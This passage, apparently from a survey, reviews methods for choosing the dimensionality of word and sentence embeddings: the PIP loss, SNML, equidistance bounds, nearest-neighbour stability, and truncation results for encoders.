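An exponent α below 0.5 magnifies weak directions, which are mostly noise. When α is 0.5 or above, these directions get little weight, so a space with far too many dimensions is only somewhat worse than the best one. Yin and Shen tested this with SVD vectors from PPMI tables and found that too many dimensions lowered scores on WordSim-353 and MTurk-771 more when α was small.

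Skip-gram and GloVe treat words and contexts symmetrically, which corresponds to α = 0.5, so they should be robust to having too many dimensions. On Text8, a small standard corpus, skip-gram with 10,000 dimensions still reached 80 to 90% of its best score on WordSim-353, MTurk-771 and the Google analogies. A loss of 10 to 20% would be large in most comparisons of word vectors, but here it came from using nearly eighty times as many dimensions as the theory recommends.

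### From a corpus to a number

Yin and Shen's procedure for choosing k has four steps:

1. Split the corpus at random into two halves and build a table from each, M₁ and M₂. The signal is the same in both, so the difference between them is noise. Half the text doubles the variance of the noise, and subtracting one noisy table from another doubles it again, so the difference has a standard deviation of 2σ. The estimate is therefore σ = ‖M₁ − M₂‖ / (2√(mn)), for tables with m rows and n columns.
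2. Compute the singular values of the table for the whole corpus, subtract 2σ√n from each, and replace negative results with zero. A square table of pure noise has singular values of up to about 2σ√n, so anything smaller could be chance.
3. Create an artificial signal table with these reduced singular values and random directions. Add random noise of standard deviation σ, factorise the result, and calculate the PIP loss against the artificial oracle for every k.
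4. Choose the k with the smallest loss.

Random directions are good enough in step 3 because the loss depends on the strengths of the directions and on the noise, and rotating the signal changes neither. One factorisation is enough for every k. Yin and Shen could also have used the estimated strengths and noise in the bound, but they found the simulation more accurate.

The procedure doesn't require word tests or training any vectors. Yin (2018) gives a longer account of the same theory in *Understand Functionality and Dimensionality of Vector Embeddings* and reports that the procedure took 42 minutes for skip-gram on Text8, while a grid search from 1 to 400 dimensions took 2.5 days. It saved less time for SVD vectors, taking 1.2 hours against 1.7 for the grid search, because one factorisation already provides vectors of every size.

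### Predictions on Text8 and Wikipedia

Yin and Shen report an interval around each calculated size. The 5% interval contains every size whose loss is above the minimum by at most 5% of the gap between the minimum and the loss of a one-dimensional space. This criterion is lenient because a one-dimensional space has a very high loss. The table gives the results for Text8, along with the sizes that scored best when Yin and Shen trained actual vectors.

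| method | calculated size | 5% interval | best on WordSim-353 | best on MTurk-771 | best on analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skip-gram | 129 | 67–218 | 56 | 102 | 220 |
| GloVe | 719 | 290–1,286 | 220 | 860 | 560 |

Three of the six test results are inside the 5% intervals, and the other three are inside the 10% intervals, which run from 48 to 269 for skip-gram and from 160 to 1,663 for GloVe. Yin and Shen take this as agreement with the theory, but it is a weak test because the intervals are so wide. The upper end of the GloVe interval is about ten times its lower end. Better evidence is the theory's prediction that GloVe needs more dimensions than skip-gram, which held on all three tests. Yin traces the difference to noise. The signal is about equally strong in both tables, but the estimated noise σ is 0.351 for the PMI table that stands in for skip-gram and 0.14 for the table of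 log counts that stands in for GloVe.

The results for SVD vectors from PPMI tables are less favourable:

| α | calculated size | 5% interval | best on WordSim-353 | best on MTurk-771 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 214 | 164–289 | 127 | 116 |
| 0.25 | 138 | 95–190 | 146 | 116 |
| 0.5 | 108 | 61–177 | 146 | 116 |
| 0.75 | 90 | 39–206 | 155 | 176 |
| 1 | 82 | 23–426 | 365 | 282 |

Except at α = 0, the best sizes on the tests all fall inside the 5% intervals. But as α rises, the calculated size falls from 214 to 82, while the best size rises from 127 to 365 on WordSim-353 and from 116 to 282 on MTurk-771. The best sizes stay inside the intervals only because the intervals widen so much. This mismatch does not refute the theory, because at α = 1 the loss changes so little with k that chance could determine where a test peaks. Still, it is a reason to trust the single calculated size less than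 the interval.

Yin also applied the method to a Wikipedia corpus of more than two billion words, using tables of the 10,000 most frequent words. It gave 391 dimensions for word2vec (5% interval 211 to 658) and 255 for GloVe (5% interval 115 to 491). Yin did not train vectors on this corpus to check these sizes. The usual 300 is inside both intervals, which is a better reason to use it than habit, but 250 and 450 are also inside both and are just as defensible.

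According to Yin, the best size generally grows with the ratio of signal to noise, so larger corpora should support more dimensions. Yin suggests 100 to 200 for corpora of 10 to 100 million words and 200 to 400 for corpora of 1 to 10 billion. On the larger corpus, the calculated size for skip-gram rose from 129 to 391, as expected, but the size for GloVe fell from 719 to 255. Yin notes that a more varied corpus can be noisier, which would lower the best size, but to explain this difference the noise would have to affect the log counts used by GloVe much more than the PMI used by skip-gram.

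### Uneven noise

The calculation assumes that every cell of the table has the same amount of independent noise. Pham and Yamanishi (2021), in *Word2vec Skip-Gram Dimensionality Selection via Sequential Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, object that nobody has verified the assumed distribution of the noise on real data. The assumption is doubtful because the error depends on how often a pair occurs. The logarithm of a count A has a standard error of roughly 1/√A, so the error in PMI is about 0.05 for a pair that occurs 400 times and about 0.5 for a pair that occurs four times. The errors are also not independent, because every cell in a word's row uses the same estimate of how common the word is.

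A single σ averages over these differences, so the threshold 2σ√n may be too low to remove noise from the rows of rare words and too high to keep weak but real distinctions among common ones. A conference reviewer of *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* raised the related concern that the PIP loss gives all words the same weight, even though most words are rare and rare words have more variable vectors. The reviewer suggested giving rare words less weight, but called the concern speculative. This would make the calculated number of dimensions fit common words better and rare words worse.

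Splitting the corpus in two also detects only the error that comes from having a limited amount of text. Both halves of an encyclopedia contain the same excess of towns, battles and biographies, so comparing them does not reveal how unrepresentative the encyclopedia is. The oracle is what an endless encyclopedia would give, which may not be the best standard for words in conversation or medical notes.

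### The choice of table

The oracle also depends on how the builder weights the counts. PMI and log counts from the same text lead to 129 and 719 dimensions because each has its own oracle. More text would reduce the noise in either table but would not show which one describes word meaning better. The procedure also can't compare values of the exponent α, because the oracle and the trained vectors always share the same one. It can find a good k only for a given table and exponent.

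For skip-gram, the PMI table also may not match the training. Narrow skip-gram models differ from a truncated SVD of that table, which did far worse than word2vec in Karkada and colleagues' tests. The calculation may still give a reasonable number of dimensions for skip-gram, but the space it simulates has very different similarities between words.

When α is above 0, the PIP loss also penalises losing a strong direction more than losing a weak one. But removing the strongest directions improved Bullinaria and Levy's vectors, so the loss may give the most weight to the part of the table that matters least for similarity.

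### Inner products and neighbours

Yin and Shen justify the PIP loss by proving that when the loss between two spaces is close to zero, the spaces are nearly rotations of each other, so their similarities and analogies nearly agree. The smallest achievable loss on a real corpus is usually far from zero, so the proof guarantees little about any particular word.

A small loss limits how much any one inner product can change, because the loss is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and no single difference can exceed it. But a table of 10,000 words has 100 million cells. If the typical inner product is off by only 0.01, the loss is 100, so one inner product could be off by almost 100. The cosines between a word and its neighbours often differ by less than 0.01.

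The table of eight words and three columns shows that the PIP loss can be a poor guide to whether nearest neighbours change. At α = 1, the table's inner products have a total size of 129.8, measured in the same way as the loss. Dropping the third column changes each inner product by 1, so the loss is 8, or 6% of the total, yet every word gets a new nearest neighbour. Dropping the first column instead gives a loss of 128 but changes no word's nearest neighbour. Doubling the length of every vector also produces a large loss, because it quadruples the inner products, but it leaves all cosines unchanged.

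Yin compared pairs of word2vec runs on Text8 with the same number of dimensions and concluded that word2vec is stable, because the squared PIP loss was at most about 5% of the squared size of the table of inner products. Without the squares, the difference is up to about 22% of the table's size, which is easily large enough to allow the changes in neighbours that Pierrejean and Tanguy observed between runs.

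May, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Downstream Performance of Compressed Word Embeddings*, tested whether the PIP loss predicts how well vectors perform in use. They compressed 300-dimensional GloVe and fastText vectors and the 768-dimensional token vectors of BERT, using methods that included reducing the number of dimensions and rounding each coordinate to a few bits. They then used the compressed vectors in systems that answer questions, judge sentiment or compare sentences. The PIP loss between the compressed and original vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.25 to 0.49 with a system's performance. Of two compressed versions, the one with the smaller loss did worse in 31 to 40% of cases, compared with 50% if the choice were random.

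May and colleagues propose a different measure, the eigenspace overlap score, which is the share of directions that two spaces have in common, regardless of each direction's strength. Its correlation with performance was 0.73 to 0.93, and it picked the worse version in 10 to 20% of cases. The score probably predicts performance well because a trained system can learn its own weight for each direction, so the original strengths matter little. Cosine similarity is computed without learned weights and still depends on those strengths. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using the PIP loss to choose vectors for a trained system, but weaker evidence about similarity.

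In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020) measured how many of a system's predictions change when its word vectors come from slightly newer text. They trained vectors of 25 to 800 dimensions on copies of Wikipedia from 2017 and 2018, then used each set to train systems that judge sentiment and find names. Neighbour overlap was among the best predictors of how many predictions changed, and better than the PIP loss. The number of changed predictions generally fell with more dimensions, levelling off at larger sizes. If the aim is a space that behaves the same way after retraining, this favours more dimensions than a test score might, but it doesn't show that the neighbours are better.

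### Shortest descriptions

Skip-gram estimates how likely each context is to appear near a given word, so another approach treats it as a probability model and uses general statistical methods to decide how many parameters it should have. Nalisnick and Ravi's stochastic-dimension skip-gram chooses the number of dimensions during training, whereas Pham and Yamanishi compare trained models of different sizes.

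Two standard methods are Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). If a model has S_W words, S_C contexts and d dimensions, it has d(S_W + S_C) parameters. For n word-context pairs to which the trained model gives a total probability P,

AIC = 2d(S_W + S_C) − 2 ln P

BIC = ln(n) × d(S_W + S_C) − 2 ln P

The preferred model under either AIC or BIC is the one with the lowest value. With 30,000 words and 30,000 contexts, one more dimension adds 60,000 parameters. This lowers AIC only if ln P rises by more than 60,000. For ten million pairs, it lowers BIC only if ln P rises by more than about 480,000, so BIC favours much smaller models.

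The theory behind both criteria assumes that the parameter estimates settle on one true value as the data grow. Skip-gram's parameters have no single true value, because rotating the word and context vectors together leaves the probabilities unchanged. Pham and Yamanishi therefore used the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that allows the shortest encoding of the data. An event with probability p under a model can be encoded in −log₂ p bits, so better predictions give shorter codes. A fair comparison must also penalize flexibility, because a flexible model can fit almost any data.

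The normalised maximum likelihood code does this by fitting the model separately to every possible data set and adding up the probability that each fitted model gives to its own data set. This sum is impossible to compute for a corpus. The sequential version (SNML) takes the word-context pairs one at a time. For each pair, it updates the model on that pair and records the probability of the context. It then does the same for every other context, as if that context had occurred instead, and divides the first probability by the sum of all of them, including the first.

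Suppose there are only two contexts. A flexible model gives the actual context a probability of 0.6 after the update, but it would have given the other context 0.6 too if that one had occurred. The adjusted probability is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.5, which takes 1 bit to encode. A more rigid model gives the actual context 0.55 and would have given the other 0.47. Its adjusted probability is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.47) = 0.54, which takes 0.89 bits. The rigid model has the shorter code although its fit is worse.

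Even the sequential version is too slow for a full corpus, so Pham and Yamanishi encode only the last part of the data, sample a tenth of the contexts, and update the model with a small training step instead of refitting it. About 6,000 pairs were enough to distinguish 30 dimensions from 65, or 130 from 200, but even a million could not settle the choice between 60, 65 and 70.

Pham and Yamanishi first tested the criteria on artificial data, where they knew the true probabilities of the contexts. For the original form of skip-gram, which calculates a probability for every context, 16 dimensions came closest to the true probabilities. SNML came nearest to that size, choosing 17, while a test on held-out data chose 13 and AIC chose 10. With negative sampling, the best size was 20, and SNML and held-out data both chose 15. The 2020 version of the paper had reported that, for the original form,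 SNML and held-out data both chose the best size, 15. A reviewer then objected that steps of five dimensions were too coarse to rank the methods, and the published results no longer show exact agreement.

The correct number of dimensions for real text is unknown, so they compared the sizes given by the criteria with the sizes that did best on word tests. The Wikipedia corpus here is the first 20,000 articles. Dashes mark cases where they found no minimum or could not run the method.

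| corpus and training | SNML | held-out data | AIC | PIP loss | WordSim-353 | MEN | MTurk-771 | analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text8, original | 65 | 65 | – | 120 | 75 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Wikipedia, original | 130 | 130 | 200 | – | 130 | 100 | 110 | 180 |
| Text8, negative sampling | 70 | 60 | 70 | 105 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 95 |

SNML mostly gives sizes closer to those that score best on the word tests than the PIP loss does. But held-out data gave the same size as SNML in two of the three rows, and anyone who trains a model can use held-out data without new theory. In every row, the best size on the analogy test was larger than the one SNML gave.

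The sizes treated as correct also vary between laboratories. For skip-gram with negative sampling on Text8, Pham and Yamanishi found the best analogy score at 95 dimensions, while Yin and Shen found it at 220 for their own skip-gram models. For MTurk-771, the best sizes were 60 and 102, respectively. The training settings differ, and these gaps are as large as most of the gaps between methods in the table. Another reviewer asked how much the exact optimum matters, since the performance of word vectors is generally robust to their size. Pham and Yamanishi write that a small error in the number of dimensions does not affect performance much.

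Even with better computation, choosing the number of dimensions by description length would not guarantee that words have the right neighbours. SNML can identify the number that predicts contexts best, but rescaling the dimensions can change the cosines between words without changing the predictions. The neighbours therefore depend partly on choices that the probabilities do not determine.

### Words at equal distances

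Patel and Bhattacharyya (2017), in *Towards Lower Bounds on Number of Dimensions for Word Embeddings*, look for a minimum number of dimensions instead of a best one. They start from the fact that n points at equal distances from each other need n − 1 dimensions. Three such points form an equilateral triangle, which needs two dimensions, and four form a tetrahedron, which needs three. If a corpus contains a set of words that are all equally far apart, a space with too few dimensions has to distort some of their distances.

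Patel and Bhattacharyya's smallest example is a corpus of four sentences: "I like cats", "I love dogs", "I hate rats" and "I rate bats". The co-occurrence rows for the four verbs are all √2 apart. When they trained skip-gram vectors on the corpus, the standard deviation of the six distances between the verbs was 0.94 in one dimension, 0.80 in two and 0.10 in three. With 15 such verbs, the standard deviation fell from 0.358 at 7 dimensions to 0.044 at 14, and two further dimensions made no significant difference.

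For a real corpus, they compute the cosine between the rows of every pair of words and look for the largest set of words in which every pair has the same cosine. In the Brown corpus, a collection of American English, this set had 62 words. They looked up how many dimensions 62 equiangular lines need and found 19. When they trained vectors of 1 to 35 dimensions on the corpus, scores on similarity, analogy and categorisation tests rose until about 19 dimensions and then levelled off.

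The step from 62 words to 19 dimensions is doubtful, however, because it treats word vectors as equiangular lines. Such lines all meet at the same angle, but a line has no direction, so cosines of 0.4 and −0.4 count as equal. Six equiangular lines fit in three dimensions (they join the opposite corners of an icosahedron), but at most four vectors in three dimensions can all have the same cosine with each other, unless they all point the same way. Rows of counts never have negative cosines, and without negative cosines, n vectors that share a cosine below 1 need n dimensions. By Patel and Bhattacharyya's reasoning, the minimum for the Brown corpus would then be 62. If scores levelled off at 19, that would mean the tests did not require the cosines to stay equal.

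There is little reason why equally distant words should stay equally distant. *Like*, *love*, *hate* and *rate* are equally far apart in the four sentences because each verb occurs once, with a different noun. More text would presumably bring *like* closer to *love* than to *hate*. Exact ties are most common where counts are small, so the method preserves the same accidents of sparse data that Landauer and Dumais wanted reduction to correct. A larger corpus has fewer exact ties among its common words, so the minimum number of dimensions the method gives could even fall as the corpus grows.

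The bound also requires exact ties, and far fewer dimensions are enough if the distances only have to be roughly equal. In 100 dimensions, the cosines between randomly chosen directions average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, so thousands of words can be roughly equally far apart, while exact equality would need about one dimension per word. For the 15 verbs, the change is also gradual, with a standard deviation of 0.111 at 13 dimensions and 0.154 at 12. Equal distances therefore set a sharp minimum only if the builder also decides how much distortion is acceptable.

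## How many close neighbours survive a change of dimensions

A word's neighbours change even between runs that differ only in their random seed, so some of the change seen when the number of dimensions changes is due to chance. Comparisons between sizes therefore need a baseline from runs that differ only in seed.

### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Wendlandt and colleagues studied the 2,521 words that occur in all seven of their text collections, which came from the *New York Times* and the European Parliament. They built vectors with word2vec, with GloVe and by SVD of a PPMI table, using 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 dimensions, and trained each word2vec and GloVe model with five different seeds. They then computed each word's neighbour overlap between pairs of spaces and fitted a linear regression to see which properties of the words, texts and methods predicted the overlap.

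Some of these properties were yes-or-no questions about the two spaces. Whether they came from the same text collection had a weight of 0.91, whether they came from the same method had a weight of 0.78, and whether they had the same number of dimensions had a weight below 0.1. This low weight doesn't establish that the number of dimensions has little influence, because the regression also included the numerical difference between the two sizes. Even a tiny weight on that difference could amount to a large effect when multiplied by a gap of several hundred dimensions. The regression explained only about 30% of the variation in overlap, so it is weak evidence either way.

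Overlap varied considerably with the kind of word, averaging 47% for numerals, 30% for nouns and 22% for punctuation marks. Frequency is a less reliable guide. In Wendlandt and colleagues' regression, frequency alone explained less than 1% of the variation, while Pierrejean and Tanguy found that the rarest and the most common words vary most. In *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, Borah, Barman and Awekar split the vocabulary into five equal groups by frequency. Overlap tended to rise with frequency, but the words within every group differed widely, so even a common word can have unreliable neighbours.

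Changing the sample of text has much the same effect as changing the seed. *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea, 2020) compared the ten nearest neighbours of *rock* in three GloVe models trained on different samples of English Wikipedia. The pairs of models shared six, seven and seven of the ten words, an average overlap of 0.67. All three lists consisted mostly of music words such as *punk* and *indie*, but *climbing* was on two of them and *sedimentary* on one. The sample therefore influenced how much the word's other meanings showed up.

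Burdick and colleagues also trained word2vec on samples of 100,000 sentences in 26 languages. Changing the random seed on one sample changed the neighbours about as much as changing the sample, and switching from Wikipedia to the Bible often changed them much more. Repeated runs with new seeds therefore give a reasonable estimate of how much the neighbours would change with another sample of the same kind of text, but a poor one for another kind of text.

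### Agreement between runs at different sizes

The disagreement between seeds depends on the number of dimensions. Borah, Barman and Awekar trained GloVe, fastText and CBOW (the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its surroundings) on four collections of 41 to 49 million words each: Wikipedia articles, news, song lyrics and parliamentary proceedings. For each number of dimensions, they trained five spaces with different seeds and averaged the overlap between them.

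Overlap rose with the number of dimensions for all three methods and levelled off after about 300, where fastText reached about 80%. GloVe's overlap was low at small sizes but close to fastText's from 300 dimensions on, and CBOW's was the lowest throughout. Borah and colleagues therefore recommend about 300 dimensions. They also cite an earlier study, on about two million words from a machine-learning conference, in which the gains faded after 200, so where this happens probably depends on the corpus.

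The repeatability of neighbours is a different argument for 300 dimensions from the ones based on test scores, but repeatable neighbours are not necessarily good ones. An exact SVD of a fixed table has no random seed, so it returns the same neighbours every time, whether the builder keeps 300 dimensions or two. A large space can also reproduce the accidents of its corpus very reliably.

Other settings change the baseline too. With more passes through the text, CBOW's runs agreed more with each other, but GloVe's agreement rose sharply between one and five passes and then fell. After 30 passes both were still below 60%, while fastText stayed near 90%. A baseline from one paper is therefore of little use for judging vectors trained with different settings.

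Leszczynski and colleagues measured how such disagreement affects systems that use word vectors. In one case, adding 1% more text to the corpus changed 15% of a system's predictions of whether a sentence is favourable. Across their tasks, doubling the number of dimensions reduced the share of changed predictions by about 1.2 percentage points on average, from starting values between 3.6% and 25.9%. Doubling the number of bits used to store each coordinate reduced it by about 1.4 points.

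They fitted these averages to vectors under about 1,000 bits per word, because the gains levelled off above that. A vector with 32 coordinates at the usual 32 bits each takes 1,024 bits. Most of the gain therefore applies to vectors that are very short or heavily rounded, and is a poor reason to go from 300 dimensions to 600.

Neighbour overlap predicted these changes much better than the PIP loss did. Across three tasks and three training methods, the share of changed predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.92 with the loss of neighbours and −0.40 to 0.56 with the PIP loss. However, the test compared spaces with the same number of dimensions trained on different text, not spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

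### Training again at another size

Borah and colleagues compared a 100-dimensional space with spaces of 50 to 800 dimensions. For all three methods, the overlap in close neighbours was highest when the other space also had 100 dimensions. It fell quickly below 100 and slowly above, with only a slight drop between 300 and 800. They attribute this to small spaces losing much of the information about meaning, and to each increase in size adding less new information than the last.

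Karkada and colleagues found that training learns the strongest directions first, which may explain how changing the number of dimensions affects a word's neighbours. Going from 100 dimensions to 50 removes fairly strong directions, while going from 300 to 800 adds only weak ones, though even those can reorder words that are nearly equally close.

The height of the curve at 100 dimensions is the seed baseline for that size, meaning the overlap between runs that differ only in their random seed. The other points can be compared with it. Suppose, as an invented example, that runs with 100 dimensions share 70% of their neighbours, runs with 300 share 80%, and runs of different sizes share 55%. If size made no difference, the mixed pairs should share roughly 70 to 80%. The shortfall of 15 percentage points or more is the effect of size, and the other changes in neighbours would have occurred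 without it.

In Borah and colleagues' experiment, the larger spaces shared more close neighbours with each other than the 100-dimensional ones did. If the difference in size had no effect, a small and a large space should therefore have shared more neighbours than two small ones. They shared fewer, so the gap between the peak and the rest of the curve probably understates the effect of the difference in size.

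When Pierrejean and Tanguy compared 100 and 600 dimensions, over 40% of a word's neighbours changed, against 17% after plain retraining, so retraining alone accounts for less than half of the change. The curve from Borah and colleagues suggests that a smaller step above 100 would have changed fewer neighbours.

### Cutting finished vectors

Truncation avoids the problem of the second run because the short vectors come from the long ones, so any neighbour that disappears does so because of the cut. Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026), in *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, started from three sets of 200-dimensional word vectors. Two came from a corpus of fairy tales, one trained with CBOW and the other with skip-gram. The third came from part of Text8 and used random indexing, which gives each context a random vector and builds a word's vector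 by adding up the vectors of its contexts.

For each set, they subtracted the average vector, rotated the space by principal component analysis, kept the leading coordinates and rescaled each vector to length 1. For 1,500 words, they then counted how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours with all dimensions were still among its ten nearest after the reduction.

| vectors | 100 dimensions | 50 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
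|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 62% | 38% | 26% |
| skip-gram | 59% | 40% | 28% |
| random indexing | 82% | 62% | 48% |

Halving the number of dimensions in the word2vec vectors removed about four of a word's ten closest neighbours, and cutting it to 32 removed more than seven. The remaining overlap is still far above chance. Each vocabulary has about 18,000 words, so two random lists of ten would share a word only about once in 180 comparisons.

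The random-indexing vectors kept more neighbours at every number of dimensions, but the fairy tales and Text8 differ in size and subject, so the table can't show whether the method or the corpus is responsible. The 200-dimensional space used as the standard of comparison may also be unreliable. Loganathan and colleagues did not retrain their vectors with another seed to see how many neighbours would change. If the fairy-tale vectors were as unstable as the neighbours of *international* in Wendlandt and colleagues' small collection of arts coverage, halving the dimensions would have changed fewer neighbours than retraining. The losses in the table are therefore real changes to the lists, but some of the lost neighbours may have been unreliable to begin with.

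The same measurement also shows large losses in modern encoders, neural networks that compute one vector for a whole sentence or document. Loganathan and colleagues used 872 sentences from film reviews and an encoder called MiniLM, whose vectors have 384 dimensions. Reducing the vectors to 256 dimensions kept 72% of a sentence's ten nearest neighbours, and the share fell to 63% at 128 dimensions, 51% at 64 and 38% at 32.

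They also tested Nomic, a 768-dimensional encoder trained with the Matryoshka method, which prepares the leading coordinates to be used without the rest. This let them compare two ways of reducing the same vectors to fewer dimensions.

| Nomic vectors cut to | 256 | 128 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| own leading coordinates | 71% | 60% | 47% |
| principal component analysis | 53% | 49% | 42% |

Principal component analysis lost almost half of the neighbours at 256 dimensions, but only another eleven percentage points between 256 and 64. This may be because much of its loss comes from subtracting the average vector, which changes the cosines before any direction is removed. Subtracting the average may also explain some of the losses in the word vectors. The overlap measured after truncation therefore also depends on what else the program does to the vectors.

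### Which words lose the most

At 32 dimensions, the share of neighbours kept varied widely between words, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points within each set. Some words lost nearly all their neighbours, while others kept half or more. Loganathan and colleagues looked for properties of the full-length vectors that predict which words lose the most neighbours, and found two that stood out.

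Retained energy is the share of a word's squared length, after subtracting the average vector, that lies along the directions the program keeps:

retained energy = ‖kept part of x‖² / ‖x‖²

The eight words in the three-column table from the discussion of SVD have an average vector of (4, 0, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 2, 1) for A and (0, 1, 1) for B. Keeping only the second column preserves 4/5 of A's squared length but only 1/2 of B's.

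This should matter because of how truncation affects the inner product. Suppose the centred vectors of two words have length 1 and retained energies e₁ and e₂. Their inner product is the sum of a part from the kept directions and a part from the discarded ones. The discarded part can be no larger than √((1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)). If both words retain 90% of their energy, truncation removes at most 0.1 from the inner product. If both retain 40%, it can remove up to 0.6, which is enough to change a list of neighbours. Rescaling the truncated vectors to length 1 then changes the cosines again, and it stretches the vectors of words with low retained energy the most.

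Neighbourhood contrast is a word's average cosine with its ten nearest words minus its average cosine with the next twenty. A word with averages of 0.80 and 0.50 has a contrast of 0.30, and small changes to its cosines will not replace many neighbours. If the averages are 0.62 and 0.60, changes of a few hundredths can replace most of the list. Rettenmeier's example of *momentum* has this kind of low contrast.

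Loganathan and colleagues calculated the partial correlation between each property and the share of neighbours kept, meaning the association that remains after accounting for the other properties, including word frequency.

| vectors | dimensions | retained energy | contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 200 to 32 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| skip-gram | 200 to 32 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| random indexing | 200 to 32 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
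| MiniLM | 384 to 64 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| GTE-small | 384 to 64 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| MPNet | 768 to 128 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Nomic, leading coordinates | 768 to 128 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Nomic, principal components | 768 to 128 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Both properties help in all eight cases, but most of the correlations are modest. The square of a partial correlation is the share of the remaining variation that the property explains. Retained energy explains about a third of it for CBOW, while contrast explains about 3% for skip-gram. CBOW and skip-gram were trained on the same fairy tales, so the training method alone can change which property matters and by how much.

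Several other plausible predictors did less well. One was density, a word's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours. Words in dense neighbourhoods kept more of their neighbours, with partial correlations of 0.50 to 0.67 for the three sets of word vectors after controlling for frequency alone. Once the regression also included energy, contrast and the other properties, density explained at most another 1% of the variation. The gap between the tenth and eleventh neighbours predicted almost nothing. Truncation moves many words at once, so a word's list of neighbours depends more on the whole group of words just outside the list than on the eleventh neighbour alone.

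Some neighbourhoods seem fragile under any disturbance, not only truncation. When Loganathan and colleagues added random noise to the MiniLM vectors instead of cutting them, at a level that did comparable damage, density still predicted which sentences kept their neighbours. The partial correlation was 0.28, against 0.42 for truncation. Retraining with a new random seed would presumably disturb the same neighbourhoods. If so, the words that lose the most neighbours in a cut are often the ones whose neighbours were already unreliable, but the experiment included no retraining to check that.

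The association with density also depends on the measure, and it disappeared when Loganathan and colleagues scored the sentences by how well their distances survived the cut in dimensions. A sentence in a loose neighbourhood can lose several neighbours from its list even though its distances to other sentences have changed no more than those of any other sentence.

Knowing which items are fragile has not yet led to better short vectors. Loganathan and colleagues gave 48 dimensions to half of the words and 16 to the other half, for an average of 32. On the 231 WordSim-353 pairs in their vocabulary, these vectors agreed with human ratings no better than vectors with 32 dimensions for every word. They point out that a cosine involves two words, so a long vector is of little use when the other word's vector is short. For a search task, they gave 128 dimensions to the queries in sparse neighbourhoods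 and 32 to the rest, which did clearly worse than 80 for every query. The first few dozen dimensions add more than later ones, so the queries cut to 32 lost more than the others gained.

Loganathan and colleagues describe these properties as correlates of the loss, not established causes. Their word vectors come from small English corpora, and a test on only 231 WordSim-353 pairs could have missed a moderate benefit from the uneven lengths. Retained energy and contrast are useful warnings that a word may lose its neighbours when dimensions are cut, but the evidence doesn't support using them to decide how many dimensions a word needs.

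### Average scores of modern encoders

Research on encoders often gives the opposite impression, that builders can discard half of a vector with hardly any effect. The usual measure of search quality is nDCG@10, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results.

*Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita et al., 2025) tested six encoders on 14 search tasks and 12 classification tasks. With half of their coordinates removed, the encoders kept about 90% of their original performance in search and 95% in classification. It made little difference whether the last half or a random half was removed. Five of the six encoders fell below 80% of their original search performance only when about 80% of the coordinates were gone. The sixth, E5-Mistral, kept 90% of its performance with a tenth of its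 4,096 coordinates.

Takeshita and colleagues tried to explain how much performance survives when vectors are shortened. They trained two models, saving versions during training, and expected vectors that spread more evenly through the space to lose more performance when cut. Training did spread the vectors out and improved the full-length scores, but the share of performance that survived halving stayed about the same. Neither correlations between coordinates nor the few coordinates with unusually large values explained how much survived.

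They then removed one coordinate at a time and found that many removals improved the scores. For the encoder E5-large, removing any one of 430 of the 1,024 coordinates raised the average classification score. A random cut would then remove harmful coordinates along with useful ones, and the two effects would partly cancel. But the individual effects are tiny, mostly in the fourth decimal place of the score, and they depend on the task. For the encoder MPNet, 595 of 768 coordinates lowered the search score when present, but only 246 lowered the classification score. It is therefore hard to say how many of these coordinates are harmful in general and how many only hurt on one set of tests.

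The effect of a cut also varies between tasks in other studies. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept only the leading coordinates of vectors from several encoders, including gte-Qwen2, whose vectors have 3,584 dimensions. Keeping the first quarter barely lowered scores on any kind of task. Further cuts hurt search and ratings of sentence similarity more than classification or grouping. gte-Qwen2 lost about 0.8 points on the grouping tasks at 128 dimensions, but about 1.5 points in search at 512. With two dimensions, it still classified texts slightly better than E5-large with all 1,024 (76.34 against 75.69).

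Their explanation is that different tasks need different amounts of detail. Encoders such as gte-Qwen2 take an instruction that describes the task, and the intrinsic dimension of the vectors for the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts varied with the instruction. The estimates for gte-Qwen2 were 10.8 with instructions for grouping, 22.0 for classification, 31.9 for search queries and 38.5 for sentence similarity. To sort texts into a few categories, the vectors only need to capture differences between the categories, but to find the best match for a query, they need to capture differences between texts on the same subject.

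*When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), which combines fewer dimensions with coarser rounding of each coordinate, reports a similar gap for gte-Qwen2. Performance on classification, grouping and sentence similarity stayed nearly flat down to 256 dimensions, while search was already worse at 1,024. Tsukagoshi and Sasano instead found sentence similarity about as sensitive as search, so which tasks are most sensitive may depend on how the vectors are shortened. At 0.01% of the original storage, each of five encoders lost more than half of its search score.

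Results are similar in specialised search. Chesnokov and Mingazov (2026), in *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise*, used Matryoshka training to teach an encoder to find code fragments that answer questions in Russian. They tested it on 3,413 questions.

| dimensions | nDCG@10 | share of full score |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.599 | 100% |
| 256 | 0.598 | 99.9% |
| 128 | 0.584 | 97.5% |
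| 64 | 0.560 | 93.5% |
| 32 | 0.503 | 83.9% |

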